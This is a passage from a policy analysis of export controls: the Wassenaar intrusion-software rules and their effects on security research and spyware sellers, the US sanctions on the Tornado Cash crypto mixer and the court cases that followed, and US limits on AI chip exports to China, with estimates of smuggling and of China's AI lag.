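- They exempted products that only provide ordinary software updates.

The first change solved most of the Chicago researcher's problem. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for getting it fixed, or analysing it with them, so selling it to a broker who keeps it secret does not seem to qualify. Ruohonen and Kimppa were less satisfied, because it was still a matter of interpretation whether the controls covered a particular exploit.

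BIS issued a new rule in October 2021, which took effect on 7 March 2022, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export controls on cybersecurity items revised*. That was more than eight years after the Wassenaar decision. A licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports lets companies send the controlled tools to most countries without applying for a licence. It generally excludes government users in a long list of countries and private users in a shorter one, though those private users can still receive tools for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. Nobody may use the exception if they have reason to know that the recipient will use the tool on a computer system without its owner's permission. This condition resembles the permission test that Bratus and colleagues suggested in 2014.

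BIS expected the rule to have minimal impact. The law firm DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) warned that the exception would help with only a narrow subset of exports because it depends so heavily on the facts of each one. The point is reasonable, although lawyers who advise exporters have some incentive to emphasise complexity. A company has to work out who its customer is, whether that customer counts as part of a government, and what the customer plans to do with the tool. A large security firm can do this work more easily than someone working alone.

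The long argument also delayed controls on sellers. Until 2022 the United States did not apply the Wassenaar intrusion software controls to American companies that sold hacking tools abroad, although older rules covered some surveillance equipment. If the 2013 controls had been written more narrowly, they might have restricted those companies years earlier.

### What researchers lost

The clearest documented loss is Hewlett-Packard's withdrawal from the November 2015 mobile Pwn2Own contest in Japan. Pwn2Own contestants break into popular phones and browsers using flaws that nobody has reported. HP's Zero Day Initiative bought the flaws, some for more than $100,000, and passed them straight to the manufacturers to fix. HP's Jewel Timpe told the news site Threatpost that the company had found no clear way to get licences quickly enough for the contest.

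Dragos Ruiu, who organised the contest, called this the "first bona fide research casualty" of the new wording (Ruiu, 2015, *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)*). He also said HP had spent a million dollars on legal advice, which HP would not confirm. Ruiu kept the contest going and looked for other sponsors, but researchers lost HP's money and its arrangements with manufacturers.

HP had sponsored Pwn2Own in Vancouver that spring, even though Canada used the Wassenaar wording. Maurer and Diamond suggest that Canada's general exemption for exports to the United States may explain this. If so, much of the burden in Japan came from the licensing procedure, and a government could avoid that burden by exempting trusted destinations without rewriting the definition.

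After HP withdrew, Zerodium, a company that trades in zero-days, offered to buy the contestants' flaws. Its customers included government organisations, and it did not commit to getting the flaws fixed. A rule meant to restrict the supply of hacking tools had removed a buyer that got flaws fixed and created an opportunity for one that might not. Maurer and Diamond thought it too soon to call this a trend.

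The French company VUPEN is harder to classify. It announced that it would do business only with approved government agencies in approved countries. James Gannon, who ran a security consultancy and opposed the rule, listed this among the harmful effects on research. But VUPEN was best known for reportedly selling zero-days to the US National Security Agency and other government agencies. Limiting which governments could buy zero-days was close to what the campaigners wanted, though the drafters said exploits were not covered.

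Like VUPEN, the organisers of Pwn2Own read the text more broadly than its drafters did. According to VUPEN's chief executive, whose account appears in Help Net Security's *Pwn2Own 2015*, they warned contestants early in 2015 that exploits were "export controlled items" and told them to consult lawyers. That warning could reasonably have deterred contestants without a legal department.

Netragard, an American penetration-testing company, stopped buying zero-days in 2015 and criticised Wassenaar when announcing the decision. It stopped mainly because it discovered that it had sold one to Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, so this is weak evidence that the controls harmed research.

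Most of the other costs were predictions. Commenters on an American rule that never took effect described hypothetical cases in which a researcher could not warn a foreign software company until a licence arrived, or the victim of an attack could not send an infected device to a foreign specialist. The security researcher Rob Graham said that the Wassenaar text came close to "outlawing security research", but it did not have that effect.

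European researchers worked under the 2013 wording for about three years before Wassenaar added the exemptions, so Europe is the best place to look for the predicted damage. There seem to be no published figures on how long they waited for licences, and no survey of how many held back a report or dropped a project. Ruohonen and Kimppa describe existing knowledge of the offensive security industry as "extremely limited", too limited to base policy on.

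EU countries received only 18 applications to export intrusion software in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). The number would be far higher if researchers were applying for licences to report ordinary bugs, so most are either exempt or not applying. The figure doesn't show how many researchers gave up on work because they were unsure of the rules, and it doesn't cover the years before the exemptions.

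### Did the spyware trade shrink?

EU countries rarely refuse a licence for surveillance technology:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences issued for cyber-surveillance exports | 330 | 293 |
| Licences refused | 20 | 13 |
| Refusals as a share of decisions | 6% | 4% |

These figures cover all cyber-surveillance items. Of the 320 applications in 2024, 233 were for systems that intercept telecommunications. The Commission does not say whether any refusals concerned intrusion software. As with American encryption licences in the 1990s, a low refusal rate may only mean that companies don't apply for sales they expect officials to reject.

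The EU publishes these numbers because of a regulation that came into force on 9 September 2021, and the European Commission presents greater transparency as one of the regulation's main aims. The regulation also covers surveillance products that are not on the control list, and exporters have had guidance since October 2024 on how to check whether a customer might misuse them. The number of licences had been rising since 2020 but levelled off in 2024. That could reflect fewer sales, more careful exporters or sales through other countries, and nobody has published the data needed to determine which.

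Some sellers have looked for more lenient jurisdictions. Gamma opened an office in Switzerland in 2013 and applied for export licences there, but reportedly later withdrew the applications. Observers believed that VUPEN was considering a move out of the EU. Sherman, Roberts and Graham (2025) discuss "strategic jurisdiction hopping" by spyware companies, along with changes of name and corporate structure. Israel, where several leading spyware companies are based, is not a Wassenaar member, although its export law refers to the Wassenaar lists.

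A company's promise to comply is also weak evidence. In February 2015 Hacking Team declared itself the first in its industry to follow the new rules. That July, hackers published about 400 gigabytes of its data, which exposed dealings with security agencies in more than 20 countries, including Sudan and Uzbekistan. The leak does not prove that Hacking Team broke the new rules, since some of those dealings may have predated them.

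Sellers can also use middlemen. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts Investigating the Role of Intermediaries* (2026) describes a supply chain so complex and opaque that outsiders struggle to hold anyone accountable. *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports that brokers and resellers in that chain have arranged sales that regional export controls would otherwise have prevented. These sales are modest evidence that the controls work on direct sales, because a seller who could get a licence would have less need to pay a broker.

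The best-known count of the spyware industry has gone up. The Atlantic Council's first edition, which covered the years through 2023, listed 435 companies, investors and people connected with spyware in 42 countries. The next edition listed 561 in 46 countries, and The Record's *US investors in spyware firms nearly tripled in 2024* reports that the number of American investors rose from 11 to 31. But the list is cumulative and includes former employees, so it can grow because researchers find more names. It also doesn't measure sales or how many people the spyware targets. The increase therefore doesn't prove that the trade grew, but it isn't evidence that the controls shrank it either.

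### Blacklisting named companies

Governments can also act against particular spyware companies without defining a category of software. In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put two Israeli companies, NSO Group and Candiru, on its export blacklist, the Entity List. Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) explains that American suppliers then needed a licence to sell to either company, which officials would refuse by default. The United States has also used financial sanctions and visa restrictions against people in the industry.

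This approach places almost no burden on researchers. The researcher in Chicago can look up the Berlin company's name in a list, and she doesn't have to decide whether her script is intrusion software. Officials can also look at what a company has sold and to whom, but by then someone has probably already used the spyware against journalists or dissidents.

A blacklist is also easier to evade than a rule about a product. *Markets matter* (Messieh, 2024) describes Intellexa, another spyware group, as a "complex web of holding companies and vendors". Officials who list one company in such a group may have to start again when another takes over its business. Being on the Entity List makes American goods and software harder for a foreign company to get, but doesn't ban it from selling spyware. The listing matters less if the company can buy what it needs elsewhere.

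Lawsuits are another way to target a single company. WhatsApp sued NSO for hacking its users, and in October 2025 a US judge ordered NSO to stop targeting them. The judge also cut the punitive damages from $167 million to $4 million (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). The order protects only WhatsApp users, and the smaller sum is a much weaker deterrent.

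In September 2026 a group of American lawmakers asked the Commerce Secretary to add Appin, an Indian company that investigators have accused of hacking for hire, to the blacklist, according to a story in Techdirt's *entity list* archive. No published study has measured how the 2021 listings affected the number of people under surveillance. The rise in the number of American investors suggests that the listings did not deter investment in the industry as a whole, although investors may have avoided the blacklisted companies.

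Export controls and blacklists also do little to restrain governments that exporting countries trust. *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping* (Starks, 2026) reports that Polish prosecutors charged nine people in December 2026 in an investigation into the use of Pegasus, NSO's spyware. Tusk alleged that NSO itself had access to the Pegasus data, though the company has long denied any such role. Poland is an EU member, so an official who judged export licences mainly by destination would have had little reason to refuse one.

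## What happened when the United States sanctioned a privacy program?

In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a set of programs that hide who is paying whom in cryptocurrency. Nobody owns its central part or can switch it off. Use fell by about 72 percent and stayed low, even after Treasury lifted the sanctions in 2025. It is much less clear whether the sanctions reduced money laundering.

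### How Tornado Cash hides a payment

Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that thousands of computers maintain together, and its currency is ether. Anyone can see the amount of every payment and the two addresses involved. The addresses have no names attached, but anyone who works out that an address is yours can read its whole payment history.

Suppose a woman wants to move 1 ether to a new address without anyone being able to follow it. She would use Tornado Cash like this:

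1. Her computer picks a long random number, which she keeps secret, and calculates a second number from it, called a commitment. Nobody can feasibly work out the secret from the commitment.
2. She sends exactly 1 ether to a shared pool, along with the commitment, which the pool adds to a public list.
3. Later, she sends the pool a zero-knowledge proof. This proves that she knows the secret behind one of the unspent commitments on the list, but not which one.
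4. The pool checks the proof and pays 1 ether to her new address.

Everyone in a pool deposits the same amount (0.1, 1, 10 or 100 ether), so the size of a withdrawal can't link it to a particular deposit. If 1,000 people each have 1 ether in the pool, an observer who guesses which deposit a withdrawal came from has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. A user who is the only depositor has no privacy.

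The pools are smart contracts, programs that run automatically on Ethereum when someone sends them a request. Federal appeals judge Don Willett (2024) explains in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that the developers gave up control of the pools in 2020 through a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. After that, no one could change or remove at least twenty contracts, including the pools.

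Other parts of Tornado Cash still involved people. The developers ran a website that made the pools easy to use. Third parties called relayers would pay the network fee on a withdrawal, so that the user didn't have to put traceable money in the new address first. A registry collected a charge from most relayers and passed it to people who had locked up a Tornado Cash token called TORN. But a user with some technical skill could skip all of this and use the pools directly.

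### Treasury's case and the lawful uses

The U.S. Treasury (2022) said that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through Tornado Cash since 2019. This included over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean state hacking team, in the largest known cryptocurrency theft at the time. Treasury also listed $96 million from one theft in June 2022 and $7.8 million from another that August. It accused Tornado Cash of repeatedly failing to impose effective controls.

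Treasury's $7 billion figure is probably far too high, because it seems to count a great deal of lawful money as laundered. The three thefts total about $559 million, or 8 percent of that figure. Prosecutors who later tried one of the founders put the criminal money at more than $1 billion (*Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*, U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York).

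Even so, the danger was serious. According to Willett's opinion, more than 65 percent of the cryptocurrency North Korea stole went through mixers like Tornado Cash in 2021, up from 21 percent in 2019, and the proceeds helped pay for its nuclear and missile programmes. Nearly a quarter of the money sent to mixers in 2022 was tied to laundering.

The other three quarters or so was not, as far as anyone could tell. Six users sued Treasury and described why they wanted privacy. Tyler Almeida had donated to Ukraine's war effort and feared that Russian hackers would trace the gift. Kevin Vitale started using Tornado Cash after someone connected his cryptocurrency activity to his home address. Plaintiffs tend to present sympathetic cases, but these are ordinary reasons to want the privacy a bank account already gives.

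### How far use fell

The main study, *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), is a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report that covers Ethereum from January 2020 to December 2023.

| Weekly average | Before sanctions | After sanctions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |
| New depositing addresses | 297 | 70 | −76% |
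| New withdrawing addresses | 439 | 163 | −63% |

The address counts only roughly indicate the number of users, because one person can have many addresses. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) found that only 75 of the 487 addresses that deposited after the sanctions had also deposited before them. It attributes this to people using new addresses to avoid being banned by exchanges.

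Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, extended the data to June 2025 and added two blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon. They report that activity fell by more than 90 percent on all three blockchains within a month. They found no rebound in the three months after the sanctions ended, although their abstract mentions a partial recovery.

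The two studies disagree about how much money stayed in the pools, which matters because users hide among each other's deposits. Brownworth and colleagues found that people rushed to withdraw in August 2022 but that the balances recovered during 2023. On average, the three smaller pools held more after the sanctions than before, and only the 100-ether pool held less. Cristodaro and colleagues report that the Ethereum pools had held more than 200,000 ether, lost over two thirds of it within 18 months and kept shrinking.

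Cristodaro and colleagues' own transaction counts don't support this. Subtracting all withdrawals from all deposits up to June 2025 leaves about 148,000 ether, down roughly a quarter from 200,000. Their average of more than 3,800 deposits a week on Ethereum before the sanctions can't be right either, because they count only 201,751 deposits in more than five years. Even if all of those had come before the sanctions, the average would have been about 1,500 a week. The New York Fed figures fit these totals much better.

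Most of the money returned to the program, but activity did not recover. A large balance that rarely moves gives users less privacy than its size suggests, because an observer can guess that a withdrawal was made by one of the few people who deposited recently.

Neither study has a proper comparison group. Brownworth and colleagues call one of their tests "difference-in-difference", but it compares pools of different sizes that were all under sanctions. A general slump in cryptocurrency could explain part of the long decline. But the initial collapse happened on three blockchains in the same week, which a slump could not easily cause, so the sanctions almost certainly caused most of it.

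### Why transactions still went through

Ethereum records payments in batches called blocks. Specialist firms called builders usually assemble the blocks, and other participants, called proposers, choose which block to add to the ledger. If all builders and proposers had refused Tornado Cash transactions, the pools would have been useless.

Ethermine, a large firm that processed transactions under Ethereum's earlier system, was among those that stopped handling Tornado Cash transactions within weeks. Many builders kept including them for a year, while the users' lawsuit left it unclear whether the sanctions were valid. On 17 August 2023 a district court ruled for Treasury, and by the end of the month builders responsible for 89 percent of blocks had stopped including Tornado Cash transactions. Brownworth and colleagues reasonably conclude that legal clarity had a large effect on compliance.

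Even this had little effect, because a transaction needs only one willing builder. Most of the remaining traffic went through a firm called Titan Builder, which made 10.6 percent of blocks. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, so a transaction that only Titan would accept had to wait about two minutes on average. If Titan had also stopped accepting these transactions, they would have been hard to process, though smaller builders could still have taken some.

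Blocks with Tornado Cash transactions earned lower fees than other blocks, and Brownworth and colleagues infer that the firms that accepted these transactions acted on principle. This doesn't quite follow, because leaving out a fee-paying transaction does not make a block more profitable. A firm with no opinion about Tornado Cash would have included it too.

Use of Tornado Cash fell mainly because the website went offline, some exchanges blocked money linked to the pools, and people were afraid of breaking the law. Cristodaro and colleagues point out that wallet apps also removed or flagged the program, and that the same apps serve several blockchains. This may be why use fell almost as far on networks with weaker ties to the United States.

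### Did the launderers leave?

Nobody has measured the displacement well. Cristodaro and colleagues could not see exchanges that happened off the blockchain or through private links between blockchains, and they describe the true displacement as unknown. The 2022 study found only a tiny rise in deposits at one rival mixer, but its data end less than two months after the sanctions.

Weekly deposits to the 100-ether pool fell by about 16,300 ether, far more than in the other pools, but it is unclear whether launderers or lawful users account for the drop. Someone laundering a huge theft would naturally use the largest pool, and so would a wealthy lawful investor, who has more to lose from breaking sanctions.

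There is also reason to expect lawful users to leave first. The United States had already sanctioned the Lazarus Group in 2019, so another prohibition was unlikely to deter it. If criminals were harder to deter than everyone else, their share of the remaining users rose. The sanctions could still have hurt them indirectly, since stolen money is easier to trace when there are fewer users, and exchanges were more willing to reject it.

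The program was easy to copy. Jerry Brito, who then ran the cryptocurrency advocacy group Coin Center, told Fortune (2022) that someone would "no doubt" relaunch the code under a new name, but that the copy would take time to attract money. Rebuilding the crowd of users is much harder than copying the code, which is probably the best argument that the sanctions made laundering harder for a while.

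### What it cost people who had done nothing wrong

Americans with money in a Tornado Cash pool could no longer lawfully withdraw it without a licence. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of Treasury that runs sanctions, said they could apply for one. But applicants had to tell the government which deposits were theirs, giving up the privacy they had used the program to get.

People who had never used Tornado Cash were at risk too, because nobody can refuse an incoming payment on Ethereum. Anyone could send a stranger a few dollars from one of its pools and put them in technical violation of the sanctions, as Fortune and Willett noted. Some exchanges and other services said they would ban addresses that had received money from Tornado Cash, so a prank could also lock someone out of their account.

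GitHub removed the project's code and suspended developers' accounts. OFAC could have said when it announced the sanctions that people could interact with the open-source code as long as they did not use it to pool or transfer money, but it did not say so until September 2022, five weeks later.

### The appeal and the delisting

The users lost in the district court in 2023 and won on appeal. On 26 November 2024 Willett and two other judges of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that OFAC had exceeded its powers. The main sanctions law, passed in 1977, lets the president block "property" in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The judges reasoned that property must be something a person can own, that ownership normally includes the right to keep others out, and that nobody can keep anyone out of the pools.

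Treasury argued that the pools were at least contracts or services, which its regulations count as property. The district court had compared them to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone with a coin. Willett answered that a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it. A contract needs two parties, he reasoned, and the pools involved only a user and code. He also concluded that the pools were not a service, since they involved no human effort and were more like a tool for providing a service.

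The ruling covers only the contracts that nobody can change, and the court did not decide whether Tornado Cash is an "entity" that Treasury could sanction. The plaintiffs had dropped their free-speech claim on appeal, so this case, like Bernstein's over encryption, produced no binding appellate ruling on whether code is speech. Willett called the concern about laundering "undeniably legitimate" and said Congress could update the law.

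He also remarked that the sanctions did not stop the North Koreans from retrieving their money. The code did still allow withdrawals, but the pools had become a worse place to hide money, though the legal argument did not depend on this.

Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on 21 March 2025. It cited the "novel legal and policy issues" of using sanctions in this area, according to Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2025). *A Whirlwind of Change* (Greenbacker, Hutchison and colleagues, 2025) notes that sanctions remained on one founder, Roman Semenov, and on two other mixers, Blender and Sinbad. The delisting also did not end the criminal cases against the founders.

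### The prosecution of Roman Storm

Roman Storm, another founder, stood trial in New York in the summer of 2025. On 6 August, after four weeks, the jury convicted him of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. It could not agree on the two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions, according to Willkie's *Tornado Cash cofounder convicted* (2025). Prosecutors could try him again on both because the jury did not acquit him.

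The conviction does not necessarily contradict the appeals court's finding that nobody controls the pools, because the founders had kept running other parts of the service. When it sanctioned Semenov, the U.S. Treasury (2023) alleged that the founders had added a screening tool to the website knowing it would be easy to evade, and that Semenov kept helping to operate the service despite evidence of North Korean laundering. The jury's split suggests that at least some jurors doubted the government's most serious allegations.

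Courts have an easier time with mixers that someone clearly runs. In September 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, the operator of Bitcoin Fog, as Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports. The parties disputed whether the evidence tied him to the service and whether Washington was the right place to try him.

### Code, operators and users

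A government can act against the code, the people who operate services around it, or the people who misuse it. Sanctioning the Tornado Cash pools left the code unchanged. The sanctions worked by frightening people who used or dealt with the pools, so they most harmed those who care about obeying the law.

Prosecuting an operator is slower than imposing sanctions, but the government has to prove what that person knew and did, and other people's money isn't frozen. The risk is that programmers can't tell how much involvement turns an author into an operator, and Storm's case has not made this much clearer. Someone who publishes a finished program and then leaves it alone seems safer than someone who maintains its website and earns from its use. This gives developers a perverse reason to give up control over tools that criminals might use.

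Acting against users means targeting the addresses that hold stolen money. Cristodaro and colleagues favour this, along with mixers that screen out those addresses and let other people in. These measures would spare most lawful users, but thieves can move money to a new address in seconds. Screening also has to be part of the pool itself, because users can bypass a website. The developers could have built it in before 2020, but neither they nor the government could add it after the ceremony.

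## What have limits on AI chips cost, and have they slowed anyone?

Nobody can copy an AI chip the way programmers can copy Tornado Cash's code, so limits on chips are more likely to work than limits on code. Since October 2022 the United States has used export licences to keep its most powerful AI chips out of China. Chinese companies are short of computing power, even though smugglers have probably supplied about a third of what they have. China's best models trail American ones by roughly seven months, but nobody has worked out how much of that gap the limits caused.

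### How a chip limit works

BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Chips above a set level need a licence. The original rule covered anything at least as capable as Nvidia's 2020 A100, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written by Chris McGuire for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank.

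Chipmakers can design products that stay just under the limits. Nvidia made the H20 for Chinese customers by cutting down its H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power.

The licence requirement also depends on the customer. The strictest rules apply to countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Since November 2023 they have also applied to companies with headquarters in those countries, so an exporter needs a licence to send H100s to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia. Later rule changes made this requirement unclear, so BIS confirmed it in May 2026 (Wise 2026, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*).

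Officials then decide each application under a stated policy. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse unless the exporter gives them a strong reason to approve. Case-by-case review starts without that presumption.

### From the first limits to the H200

BIS said it tightened the limits in October 2023 to stop China getting technology to modernise its military (BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). In December 2024 the United States also restricted high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in order to work quickly.

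In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing to most of the world. Close allies would have been able to buy freely, countries such as China would have been able to buy essentially nothing, and everyone else would have faced quantity limits and heavy paperwork. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, saying the rule stifled innovation and damaged relations with other countries.

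In 2025 the United States tightened its limits on chip sales to China, then loosened them. In April the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. In July it said it would grant those licences. According to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026), the Chinese authorities then told companies not to buy H20s, and Nvidia stopped making them. In December President Trump went further and approved sales of the H200.

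The formal rule followed in January 2026. Applications to export the H200 to China are now reviewed case by case, rather than presumed denied. According to the Federal Register notice, exporters must certify that American customers have enough of the chips, that production for China won't take factory capacity from those customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chips. Buyers in China must also vet their own customers, including anyone who uses the chips remotely (Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China*, 2026).

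Few Chinese companies bought Nvidia's H200 chips. Brookings reports that American regulators had approved ten buyers by mid-May 2026, but Beijing objected and Nvidia had not sold them any. H200 sales in China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in its second quarter, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). That revenue runs to tens of billions of dollars a quarter, so those sales could still have been worth a few hundred million.

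### The position in December 2026

A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer belongs to a company headquartered in the United States, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule and restricts data centres anywhere that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, or about 760 H100s.

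Congress may soon add to these limits through three bills attached to the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would tighten limits on chipmaking machines, and the Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips are. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the package on 3 December (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

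The same day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Scott's committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation, but did not get a number. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, calls the number of diverted chips the most important fact the hearings could have established.

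### How many chips got through

The most careful public estimate of AI chip smuggling into China comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. It puts the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip, so a newer chip counts as more than one.

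Epoch AI estimated how many chips were smuggled to China using evidence from both the exporting and receiving ends. At the exporting end, it added up the chips reported in indictments and news investigations to have left lawful supply chains, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total to account for false allegations and chips that may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling.

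Estimates of how many chips were smuggled depend most on the share of smuggling that investigators are assumed to detect. Suppose they know about 150,000 H100-equivalents that really did reach China. If they detect a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is 600,000. If they detect a tenth, it is 1.5 million, and if they detect four fifths, it is under 190,000. Epoch AI's central guess is about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The detection rate is very uncertain, and Epoch AI gives the top of its range as 80 percent in the main text but 60 percent in a footnote.

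Epoch AI also made an estimate from sales in China, multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each sold. Press reports suggested that there were between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. This method gave a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 for the export method. The combined median is close to the higher figure because both distributions have long upper tails.

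Two other estimates that look similar provide little independent support. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents in total. ChinaTalk's figure and Epoch AI's dealer method both build on the think tank's estimate.

Two cases account for about 90 percent of the alleged diversion. One is the $2.5 billion server scheme that BIS described to Congress. Employees of the American server maker Supermicro are among the accused. The indictment states only that $510 million worth of servers reached China, though it implies that much more did. The other case is Megaspeed, which imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia could locate about 86,000. If the other 50,000 were found outside China, the estimate would fall considerably.

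Megaspeed's history also shows how weak a rule based on headquarters can be. McGuire, citing the New York Times, writes that a newly created Singapore company took it over in November 2023, three weeks after the United States blocked sales to Chinese-headquartered firms. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, but went on to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips without needing a licence.

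C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used public records to trace smaller routes. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million as part of larger contracts with uncredentialed suppliers. It also traced 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Their combined value equals about a third of 1 percent of Megaspeed's $4.6 billion of imports. C4ADS is surely right that its counts are too low. But these small routes are better documented than the large totals, which rest on a few big cases that no court has fully examined.

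By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. Its figures imply a share of about a fifth at the low end of its range and more than half at the high end.

### China's shortage of computing power

The limits may still have slowed Chinese AI companies despite large-scale smuggling. Smuggled chips cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI, and Chinese buyers would probably not pay that if they could get enough good chips at home. McGuire reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, has repeatedly named computing power as its biggest constraint.

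Chinese chips have not filled the gap. When McGuire compared company roadmaps in December 2025, the best American chips were about five times as powerful as the best from Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips. He expected them to be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027. Huawei's plans for 2026 showed new chips less powerful than its existing best. McGuire assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate he cites for completed chips, and still put its total output at about 5 percent of Nvidia's. He forecast 4 percent for 2026 and 2 percent for 2027. McGuire supports the limits, but his assumptions favour Huawei.

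Brookings disagrees, arguing that China's companies and armed forces can now manage with domestic chips and that evasion looks marginal. But evasion that supplies a third, or even a fifth, of a country's computing power isn't marginal. Brookings has better evidence in prices. By some estimates, Chinese models cost users about one sixth as much as the leading American ones, and a severe shortage should push prices up. But smaller, more efficient models also cost less to run, so low prices don't rule out a shortage.

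### The lag of Chinese models

How far behind Chinese models are depends on the measure:

| Source | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months behind on average, range 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, a US government testing centre | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months behind |
| DeepSeek | Its own V4 model | 3 to 6 months behind |
| Stanford's AI Index | Top models of each country, 2026 | 2.7 percent lower performance |

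Epoch AI and CAISI (2026) give similar estimates. DeepSeek's own estimate, reported in CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, is not far from theirs, considering that the company was judging its own product. The Stanford figure, reported in Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), looks very different but can also be true, because leading models score close together and a gap of a few percent can take months to close.

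Whether Chinese models are catching up with American ones is less clear. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which ranked third on an independent index of model quality, behind one Anthropic and one OpenAI model (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). But CFR suggested in the spring that the gap might be widening, because American companies were using AI to speed up their own research.

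Chip limits probably explain part of the lag in Chinese AI models. Even Brookings, which considers the policy a failure, says the limits have left those models months behind. But there is no similar country without limits to compare China with. American cloud companies spend about seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. McGuire attributes that gap mainly to the chip shortage, but Chinese companies might have spent less anyway.

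The lag may also be the wrong thing to measure, because China could have models nearly as good as America's and still be unable to use them as widely. Training one excellent model takes a great deal of computing power, and running millions of copies of it for customers, researchers or soldiers takes far more. How much use each country gets out of its models matters at least as much as the lag for the military purpose that BIS gave in 2023. There are good public comparisons of the best models but no comparable measure of that use.

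### Huawei and the argument that the limits backfire

Critics say the limits gave China's chip industry the customers it had lacked. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* points out that Beijing had pressed companies for decades to buy Chinese chips, with disappointing results, because foreign ones were better. Once Washington could cut off the foreign supply at any time, buying Chinese became safer. CSIS cites a projection that domestic firms will supply 50 percent of China's AI chip market in 2026. Chinese toolmakers' share of China's chipmaking equipment market rose from 25 to 35 percent between 2024 and 2025.

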